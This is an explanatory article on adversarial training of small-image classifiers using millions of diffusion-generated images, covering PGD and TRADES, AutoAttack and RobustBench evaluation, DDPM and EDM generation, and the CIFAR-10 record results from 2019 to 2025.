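# Adversarial training on millions of diffusion-model-generated images

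## Adversarial training, its need for data, and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An ordinary classifier may correctly label a photograph of a ship, then label it a truck after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by altering the training images to fool the classifier during training, and fitting the classifier to the correct labels of the altered images. The method needs far more images than ordinary training does, and the benchmark datasets are small. Since 2021, researchers have made up much of the shortfall with millions of images generated by diffusion models. Most of the record results since then on four benchmarks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet) have come from classifiers trained this way.

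### Adversarial examples and threat models

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image is a list of 3,072 integers from 0 to 255, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Researchers usually divide these integers by 255, which is why fractions appear below. A classifier turns the list into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as a valid image that lies within a distance ε of x and receives a different label. The distance measure and the value of ε determine the threat model, which is the set of perturbations the attacker can use.

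Two threat models are common in this field. Under the ℓ∞ model with ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 levels. Under the ℓ2 model with ε = 128/255, or about 0.5, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can then change a single value by 128 levels, or all of them equally by only about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by 8 levels, as the ℓ∞ model allows, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so robust accuracies are, as expected, higher under ℓ2.

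Both limits are small enough that the image's true label should not change. They are also artificial, since a real attacker has no reason to respect them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) concede in *RobustBench* that resistance to such perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### The training objective and one step of it

Ordinary training looks for classifier weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

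min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current classifier's loss, and the outer minimization is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that increase the loss.

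With PGD-10, the ten-step version, and ε = 8/255, a training step starts by adding a random offset of between −8 and +8 levels to every pixel value in a batch of images. The program then runs ten attack steps with the weights frozen. In each one, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value and uses only the sign to move the value two levels in the direction that raises the loss. A projection then returns any value more than 8 levels from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted level. For example, suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and its random offset takes it to 103. If the gradient stays positive, the first two steps move the value to 105 and 107. The third would move it to 109, but the projection cuts it back to 108. After the ten steps, the program computes the loss on the attacked images with their original labels and updates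 the weights once.

The step size of 2/255 follows the rule used in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which is 2.5 times ε divided by the number of steps. Ten steps of two pixel levels cover 20 levels, enough to cross the permitted range of 16, so the search can reach the whole range from any random start. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which makes adversarial training typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

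### TRADES

Mądry's objective uses attacked images only, and accuracy on unmodified images suffers for it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss in which the experimenter sets the exchange rate. They split the classifier's error under attack into the share of images that it gets wrong with no attack at all and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where a perturbation can carry them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each. In the notation of later papers such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), with a weight β where Zhang and colleagues wrote 1/λ, it is

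CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image and x′ ranges over all images within ε of x. The cross-entropy term CE is small when the classifier gives the true class a high probability, so it looks after accuracy on clean images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they part. It penalises any change of prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right, and so pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images. PGD supplies x′ here too, except that it climbs the divergence in place of the cross-entropy. At x itself the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the search has to begin with a small random nudge.

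The trade-off is large on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 with ResNet-18, a small standard network, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The divergence term does not use the label y, so images that no person has labelled can still contribute to that half of the loss.

### Measuring robustness

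Researchers report two figures for a robust classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may choose any perturbation in the threat model. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so in practice researchers run an attack and measure the share of images still classified correctly. The attack may miss perturbations that would cause errors, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make the classifier look more robust than it is.

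In an early example from Mądry and colleagues, the same CIFAR-10 classifier scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step gradient attack, 50.0% against PGD-7, and 45.8% against PGD-20.

More steps do not always help, though. Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness figures to two features of standard PGD, its fixed step size and its usual objective, cross-entropy. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, below what a better-tuned search would reach. With cross-entropy, very large classifier scores bring the probability of the true class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, leaving the attack no direction to move in. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can therefore disable the attack without changing any of the classifier's decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel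 value, and dividing the scores by a constant gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far, with cross-entropy as its objective;
- the same search with an objective that rescaling the scores cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
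- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 classifier fell from a published 66.9% to 26.9%. Figures from PGD-40 and similar attacks are still useful for following a training run, but they are not directly comparable with AutoAttack figures.

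RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues themselves rerun AutoAttack on submitted classifiers, and they mark entries that used extra data, which gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because these defences tend to obstruct attacks without removing the underlying weakness. If another attack reduces a classifier's accuracy below its AutoAttack figure, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure.

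In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers on the leaderboard under the ℓ∞ model, published between 2018 and 2024. They average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust, a very large network of the WideResNet family, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it misclassifies about one test image in four under attack. Robust classifiers also still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%, although that comparison is a little unfair because the architectures differ. Bunzel found that robust classifiers score 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary classifiers of the same or a closely related architecture.

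### Four small datasets and a shortage of images

Nearly all the results on generated images come from these benchmarks:

| Dataset | Content | Training images | Test images | Classes | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects, animals, plants | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 32 × 32 |
| SVHN | digits from house numbers | 73,257 | 26,032 | 10 | 32 × 32 |
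| TinyImageNet | a reduced selection from ImageNet | 100,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 64 × 64 |

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are plenty for ordinary classification but appear to be too few for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had expected larger networks to bring further gains on the dataset. Capacity does matter, since small networks trained against PGD in their experiments sometimes predicted the same class for every image. But Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that a wide network already classifies almost all the training images correctly, even under attack. On test images, the same network reached about 87% clean accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy, about 50 points below its robust accuracy in training. Its robustness therefore generalised poorly to new images. Prolonged training can make this problem worse, an effect called robust overfitting.

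Schmidt and colleagues proved, in a simple model, that a lack of data alone can produce such a gap. The model has two classes, and an "image" is a list of d numbers. The images of one class scatter around a mean vector μ and those of the other around −μ, with independent Gaussian noise on every coordinate. The length of μ is √d, so a typical coordinate of the mean has size 1. The noise has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4), so for large d it is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate.

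Ordinary learning still needs only one labelled example here. Multiplying the example by its label (+1 or −1) gives the weights of a linear classifier. With high probability, this classifier's error is at most 1%, because small agreements with μ add up over thousands of coordinates while the noise largely cancels.

Now suppose an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to ε. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise, and the attacker can exploit every noisy weight by pushing its coordinate in the harmful direction. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Schmidt and colleagues showed that about ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, and that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, no better than guessing. The lower bound holds because a learner can form only a faint estimate of μ from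 n examples. If every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other, and the learner can then no longer tell the classes apart from the data it has.

For a fixed ε, the extra demand for data therefore grows with the square root of the number of input values, and no learning algorithm can avoid it. For a 32 by 32 colour image, √d is about 55, but this doesn't predict how much more data CIFAR-10 needs, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution. The demand also depends on how the data is distributed. In a companion model where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single example again suffices for a robust classifier. In *More Data Can Expand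 the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) showed that in both Gaussian and binary models, more data can widen the gap in test error between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it.

The evidence that adversarial training on photographs needs more data is mainly experimental, and it is fairly strong. Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of increasing size and found that robust accuracy needed many more images than clean accuracy to reach any given level. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images including its supplementary set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites a network that reached 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with additional photographs and 57.14% without them. The additional photographs had no human labels, but theory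 suggests that this need not matter much. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) separates robust error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures the stability of predictions under attack. The stability part, like the divergence term in TRADES, requires no labels.

### Diffusion models and the Fréchet inception distance

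A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. It trains on real images with added random noise, ranging from faint grain to complete static, and learns to estimate the clean image or, equivalently, the noise. To produce a new image, a program starts from pure static and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Different starting static yields a different image, so the supply is unlimited. Work on adversarial training mostly uses two diffusion models, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) of 2020 and EDM, which Karras and co-authors published in 2022.

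The common yardstick for such generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, researchers pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and record the activations of one of its late layers. They summarise each set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of those activations, and take

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

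which is zero when the two summaries coincide and grows as they separate. Lower is closer to the real images. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, give 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for EDM, although they could not tell the two generators' images apart by eye. FID compares whole collections and does not check whether any single image matches its class label. Nor does it penalise a generator for copying its training set, which would score very well and add nothing for a classifier to learn from.

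## From real unlabeled photographs to generated images in the record results

Researchers used real photographs as extra training images before they tried images generated by diffusion models. According to Gowal and colleagues, four groups proposed adding unlabeled photographs to adversarial training at about the same time in 2019. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and co-authors took about 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled selection from the same collection, so the added photographs could closely resemble its images. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned each photograph a class, known as a pseudo-label because no person chose it. The robust classifier then trained on these photographs together with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

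Their classifier was a WRN-28-10, a WideResNet with 28 layers, a width factor of ten and about 36 million parameters. RobustBench lists it at 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model with ε = 8/255, which applies to every score below unless ℓ2 is mentioned. TRADES reached 53.08% robust accuracy with a slightly larger network and without the unlabeled photographs. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), by Uesato, Alayrac and co-authors, used a similar method and reached 56.03%.

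The comparison that Gowal and colleagues cite, 65.87% robust accuracy with photographs and 57.14% without, comes from an earlier paper by Gowal and co-authors, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (October 2020). Both figures are for WRN-70-16, a WideResNet with about 267 million parameters. The photographs also raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. Adding photographs helped more than using a larger network, as the small WRN-28-10 reached 62.76% with photographs, well above WRN-70-16 without them. Without photographs, network size made almost no difference at this scale, and the much shallower WRN-34-20 was only 0.3 points behind WRN-70-16. The gap was similar on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy was 36.88% with photographs and 30.03% without.

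By 2021 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection because it contained offensive images, and Gowal and colleagues counted not needing it among the benefits of generated images. Wang and colleagues also point out that external images, even unlabeled ones, are not always available for a task.

### DDPM images in 2021

Generated images did not look like a promising substitute for real photographs. Based on ordinary, non-adversarial training, many researchers believed that generative models produced too little variety and that a classifier trained on their output would do worse than one trained on the original images.

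*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., March 2021) added one million DDPM images to CIFAR-10 and reached 64.20% robust accuracy with WRN-70-16 and 64.58% with the deeper WRN-106-16. A WRN-70-16 trained on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images reached 66.56%, more than two points higher than the same network with generated images. Clean accuracy differed more, at 92.23% with photographs and 88.54% with generated images.

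Gowal and colleagues then raised the number of DDPM images to 100 million. Their WRN-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, about nine points above the previous year's 57.14%, an increase they describe as the largest so far among classifiers trained without external data. It recovered nearly all of the robust accuracy that photographs had provided, but its clean accuracy, 88.74%, was still 3.5 points below that of the classifier trained on photographs. Their small network, PreActResNet-18, reached 58.50% robust accuracy with the 100 million images, more than the far larger WRN-70-16 had reached in 2020 without generated images.

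*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, a 2022 conference paper by Sehwag and co-authors, used a similar idea. With 10 million generated images, they reached 62.79% with a ResNeSt-152, which is from a different network family, and 60.27% with WRN-34-10. According to Wang and colleagues, by early 2023 every top-ranked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifier on RobustBench trained without external datasets used DDPM images.

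RobustBench counts these classifiers as using no extra data, which is accurate in the sense that both the DDPM and the classifier that labelled its images learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This also makes the results surprising, because the generator had no more information about ships and trucks than the robust classifier did.

Outside the main CIFAR-10 ranking, real photographs kept a clearer lead over generated images. On CIFAR-100, the best classifier trained with DDPM images reached 34.64% robust accuracy, while one trained with photographs had reached 36.88% in 2020. Under the ℓ2 threat model on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 80.42% with DDPM images and 82.32% with photographs.

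### EDM images from 2023 onwards

Wang and colleagues tested whether images from a better diffusion model would train a better classifier. They replaced the DDPM images with EDM images and otherwise used almost the same training pipeline as Rebuffi and co-authors. With 50 million of these images, their WRN-70-16 reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. No adversarially trained classifier had previously passed both 90% clean and 70% robust accuracy without external data. Their smaller WRN-28-10, trained with 20 million images, reached 67.31% robust accuracy, higher than any earlier WRN-70-16, including those trained with extra photographs.

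Their results on the other benchmarks were just as strong:

- on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 95.54% clean and 84.86% robust accuracy;
- on CIFAR-100, 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy, eight points above the best earlier robust accuracy without external data;
- on SVHN, 95.56% clean and 64.01% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10, about three points above the best DDPM result.

On both CIFAR datasets, these classifiers were also more robust than the best ones trained on photographs. The clear advantage of generated images is their quantity, and these results don't show that a single EDM image is more useful than a single photograph. The classifiers trained on photographs date from 2020 and 2021 and used training sets a small fraction of the size. When Wang and colleagues used only one million EDM images and a fairly short training run, their WRN-70-16 reached 65.54%, about a point below the 2021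 classifier trained on photographs.

*Robust Principles* (Peng and co-authors, 2023) set the next record, 71.07%, by training a WideResNet redesigned for robustness with 50 million generated images. That is 0.38 points above Wang and colleagues' result, or 38 more of the 10,000 test images. Robust accuracy varies a little between runs of the same recipe. Wang and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 configuration five times and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points, but they did not have the resources to repeat their other runs. The redesigned network may well be better, but a difference this small between two single runs is only modest evidence for it.

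Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, made a larger advance by using a bigger network, more generated images and more computation. They trained a WRN-94-16 on 300 million distinct generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and chose their settings using formulas fitted to smaller runs. RobustBench lists the result at 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Their smaller WRN-82-8 reached 71.59% robust accuracy, also above the previous record. Their experiments used images from EDM and from two other generators, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance, whose FID was slightly lower than EDM's.

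### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues still held first place in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, and no entry was newer than 2024. The top ten entries all depended on generated images. Six were classifiers trained directly on them, and the other four modified such a classifier or combined it with another. The best entry trained on photographs ranked eleventh, with the 66.56% from 2021.

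Two of the four derived entries come from MeanSparse, a June 2024 method that needs no further training. It inserts an operator at the activation functions of a trained robust classifier to suppress small deviations of a feature from its average, on the theory that attacks exploit these deviations while correct classification hardly depends on them. Applied to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, MeanSparse raised AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%, the figure Bunzel gives for the most robust classifier on the leaderboard.

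A stronger attack eliminated that gain. Suppressing small deviations also suppresses the gradients on which most of AutoAttack relies. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing gradients through a smoother substitute for the operator, while still testing each perturbed image on the real classifier. This lowered robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. The MeanSparse version of Peng's classifier fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the unmodified classifier. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, MeanSparse dropped from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the classifier it modified. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, so MeanSparse holds none of the three records.

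The other two derived entries improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness somewhat. MixedNUTS (2024) combines the predictions of a robust classifier, trained with 50 million generated images, with those of a more accurate ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The trade-off is much more favourable on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is 83.08%, almost eight points higher than that of Wang and colleagues, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method of the same type, ranks below fifth on both datasets but has the highest clean accuracy among the leading entries on each, with 95.23% on CIFAR-10 and 85.21% on CIFAR-100.

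Wang and colleagues still ranked first on CIFAR-100 in April 2026, three years after their paper, and the top six entries there all use generated images. They also lead the ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10 that Croce and colleagues publish with their software package, at 84.97%, slightly above the 84.86% in the original paper. The package has no ranking for SVHN, so the 64.01% there comes from Wang and colleagues' own evaluation.

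Classifiers on the leaderboard that use no additional images, real or generated, have improved little. The best on CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-20 published in 2024, has 58.09% robust accuracy, one point more than WRN-70-16 reached in 2020 and more than 15 points below the current leader. On CIFAR-100 the best figure without additional images is 32.52%, ten points behind Wang and colleagues. Part of the difference surely reflects less effort, because few groups had a reason to spend large amounts of computation on the original 50,000 images alone once generated images were known to work. Still, a one-point gain in four years suggests that better losses and architectures would not have produced the recent records by themselves.

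### Results since 2024

At least one later paper reports three robust accuracies above the leading RobustBench figures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 86.06% robust accuracy under ℓ2, and 44.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues measured these with their own run of AutoAttack, and the April 2026 RobustBench rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do not include them.

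Their classifier is a vision transformer, ViT-L/2, which divides an image into patches of two by two pixels and learns how the patches relate to one another. Such networks had done poorly in adversarial training on small datasets, and Wu and colleagues blamed overfitting. They trained theirs on the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had already made, so the gain over the 70.69% of 2023 owes nothing to a better generator. It came from the new classifier and from much longer training. After 2,000 epochs, the same number that Wang and colleagues used, ViT-L/2 had reached 72.17%. The remaining 2.8 points came with an extension to 10,000 epochs. (An epoch here is a pass of 50,000 images, whatever the size of the generated set.)

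Wu and colleagues report an improvement of 3.9 points over Peng's 71.07%, but the improvement over the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues is about 1.3 points. The result is still notable because it took 50 million generated images, compared with 300 million for the 2024 record.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds the diffusion model's internal representations as a second learning signal while the classifier trains on generated images. It reports higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tests the method on CIFAR-10 with zero to 50 million generated images. If the gains hold up, a diffusion model contains information useful to a robust classifier that training on its images alone does not transfer efficiently.

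### What changed from one record to the next

The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results. Each robust accuracy is the lowest that RobustBench lists for that classifier, except in the last row, which gives Wu and colleagues' own figure. "External data" means images from outside CIFAR-10's training set.

| Year | Work | Generator | Generated images | Classifier | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | External data |
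|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and co-authors | none | 0 | WRN-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 | photographs |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | none | 0 | WRN-70-16 | 85.29 | 57.14 | no |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | none | 0 | WRN-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 | photographs |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and co-authors | DDPM | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 88.54 | 64.20 | no |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and co-authors | none | 0 | WRN-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.56 | photographs |
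| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | DDPM | 100 million | WRN-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 | no |
| 2022 | Sehwag and co-authors | DDPM | 10 million | ResNeSt-152 | 87.30 | 62.79 | no |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | EDM | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 | no |
| 2023 | Peng and co-authors | EDM | 50 million | modified WRN-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | no |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | EDM or similar | 300 million | WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | no |
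| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | EDM | 50 million | ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 | no |

The generator, classifier size, batch size and training length often changed together, so the difference between two rows is not the effect of the images alone. For example, the record rose nine points, from 57.14% in 2020 to 66.10% in 2021. Both classifiers are WRN-70-16 networks, but the first trained for 200 epochs with batches of 512 images and the second for 2,000 epochs with batches of 1,024. Robust overfitting ruled out simply training the first network ten times longer. Some of the benefit of generated images may therefore be that they make long training worthwhile, in which case it makes little sense to divide the nine points between the images and the extra epochs.

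Two comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the generator. Rebuffi and co-authors reached 60.73% robust accuracy with DDPM, and Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% with EDM, both using WRN-28-10, one million generated images, batches of 1,024 and 800 epochs. Clean accuracy also rose by four points. Pang and co-authors reached 63.74% with DDPM in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), and Wang and colleagues reached 65.54% with EDM, both using WRN-70-16, one million images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs. The better generator seems to add two or three points on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues then went from 65.54% to 70.69% by increasing the number of images from one million to 50 million, doubling the batch size and training five times as long, all in the same run.

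The gain from switching from DDPM to EDM images was quite different on other datasets. On SVHN, with one million images and equal batch sizes and epochs, the switch added only 0.8 points, and most of the improvement in the new record came with the larger image set and longer training. On CIFAR-100, the switch added 4.3 points with WRN-28-10 and 5.0 with WRN-70-16.

Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2, a smaller vision transformer, for 1,000 epochs, varying only the mix of real and generated images in the training data. It scored 56.85% against PGD-40 when trained on CIFAR-10's own images alone, and 73.77% when trained on nine generated images for every real one. The 17-point difference probably overstates the benefit of the generated images, because the runs did not use early stopping and a shorter run on the real images might have scored higher. But that seems unlikely to account for most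 of the difference.

Even the comparisons between DDPM and EDM combine several changes. Rebuffi and co-authors used CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, but Wang and colleagues did not. Pang and co-authors had also changed the training loss. In the DDPM work of Rebuffi and Gowal, a separate classifier labelled each finished image, whereas Wang and colleagues used EDM to generate images of a chosen class and used that class as the label. A labelling classifier makes more mistakes with 100 classes than with ten, so better labels may partly explain why CIFAR-100 gained the most.

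## Generating, labelling and filtering the images

Before adversarial training starts, researchers generate the extra images, give each one a class label and store them. They could instead generate images during training, but Gowal and colleagues prepared theirs in advance for efficiency. Other groups can also reuse a stored set.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The DDPM comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They rescale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1 and destroy each training image in 1,000 small steps. Step t shrinks the image slightly, multiplying it by √(1 − β_t), and adds Gaussian noise with variance β_t. The variance rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. A program doesn't have to run the steps one by one, because many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose. It can jump to any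 step with

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the real image, ε is noise with a variance of 1, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. After 250 steps the image keeps about 72% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.69. After 500 steps the contrast is down to 28%, and after 1,000 it is below 1%.

In each round of training, the program picks a real image, a step t and some noise ε at random, and computes x_t. The network ε_θ receives x_t and t and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

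‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training images. The exact bound gives each step its own weight, and they dropped the weights. This improved the FID of their CIFAR-10 images from 13.51 to 3.17. The exact weights emphasise steps with very little noise, so dropping them lets the network concentrate on the harder steps.

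Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, x_1000, and repeats

x_(t−1) = ( x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z

until it reaches x_0. Each step removes a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise z, except for the last, which adds none. One large step would not do. Many different clean images could lie behind a very noisy one, and a network that minimises squared error responds with their average, which is a blur. As the noise falls, fewer images remain possible and the estimate sharpens. The price is 1,000 runs of the network for a single 32-by-32 picture.

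### What EDM changed

EDM trains a network for essentially the same task, but Karras, Aittala and colleagues redesigned both the training and the sampler, which turns noise into an image, in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). They treated the two as largely separate problems and first tried their sampler on networks that other groups had trained.

In EDM the image does not shrink as the noise grows, and the standard deviation of the noise, σ, takes the place of the step number. Generation starts at σ = 80, which is 160 times the typical spread of the pixel values. The network D(x; σ) estimates the clean image behind x, and the sampler follows the equation

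dx/dσ = ( x − D(x; σ) ) / σ

from σ = 80 down to zero. The numerator is the network's estimate of the noise in x, so the equation removes that noise in proportion as σ falls. The sampler adds no fresh noise on the way, and the starting noise alone determines the final image. With this noise schedule, the path is almost straight when the noise is very strong or very weak and bends mainly in a narrow range between. A sampler can cover a nearly straight path in large steps with little error.

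For N steps, Karras and colleagues choose the noise levels

σ_i = ( 80^(1/7) + i/(N − 1) · ( 0.002^(1/7) − 80^(1/7) ) )^7

for i from 0 to N − 1, followed by a final step to zero. With 20 steps, the first one takes σ from 80 to about 60. After ten steps σ is about 2, and the nineteenth step takes it from 0.007 to 0.002. The exponent 7 sets how strongly the steps crowd together at the low end. An exponent of 3 would spread the numerical error almost evenly, but exponents between 5 and 10 gave much better images, which suggests that errors near the end do the most damage.

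The other change to the sampler is Heun's method. Euler's method, the simplest way to follow such an equation, computes the direction at the current point and keeps to it for the whole step. Heun's method takes that step provisionally, computes the direction again at the new point, and then repeats the step from the start using the average of the two directions. Halving the step size cuts the error of a single Euler step to about a quarter, and that of a Heun step to about an eighth. Each Heun step needs two runs of the network, except the final step to zero, which needs only one because the correction would require dividing by zero. Twenty steps therefore take 39 runs, compared with DDPM's 1,000.

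The training changes improved the images further. When a network predicts noise, as DDPM's does, converting the prediction into an image multiplies its errors by σ, which is a serious problem at σ = 80. EDM's network gradually switches from predicting the noise to predicting the image as σ increases. Training also concentrates on intermediate noise levels, with about two thirds of the examples between σ = 0.09 and σ = 1. At lower levels the remaining noise hardly matters, and at higher levels the best possible estimate is close to the average of the whole dataset. The network trains on both original and geometrically transformed images, and receives the details of each transformation as an extra input. Setting that input to zero during generation keeps the transformations out of the new images.

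With the new sampler used throughout, these training changes lowered the CIFAR-10 FID from 3.01 to 1.97 for a model without class labels and from 2.48 to 1.79 for one with them.

### Labels from a classifier or from the generator

The original DDPM is unconditional, meaning that it generates images without being given a class, so the images have to be labelled separately. Gowal and colleagues labelled them with an ordinary WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10's own images, which classified 95.68% of the test images correctly. They generated and labelled images until they had 100,000 for each of the ten classes. For CIFAR-100, they collected 10,000 per class, using a classifier that was only 79.98% accurate. If these classifiers make mistakes on generated images as often as on real ones, about 43,000 of the million CIFAR-10 labels and about 200,000 of the million CIFAR-100 labels are wrong. The true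 numbers could be higher or lower, since a generated image may be easier to recognise than a photograph or may not clearly show anything.

To find out how much labelling errors matter, Gowal and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with less accurate labelling classifiers. With a classifier that was 74.47% accurate, and so mislabelled about a quarter of the generated images, robust accuracy fell from 60.73% in their main experiment to 58.15% for WRN-28-10, and from 63.58% to 59.83% for WRN-70-16. These drops of 2.6 and 3.8 points are fairly small. Both models still beat 57.14%, the best result at the time without additional images, and WRN-28-10 averaged only 54.44% without generated images. A likely reason for the small drops is that a mislabelled image still contributes to the label-free divergence term in TRADES.

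If robust accuracy rises linearly with labelling accuracy, the WRN-28-10 results suggest that it gains about 0.12 points for each percentage point of labelling accuracy. Eliminating the remaining 4% labelling error on CIFAR-10 would then add about half a point.

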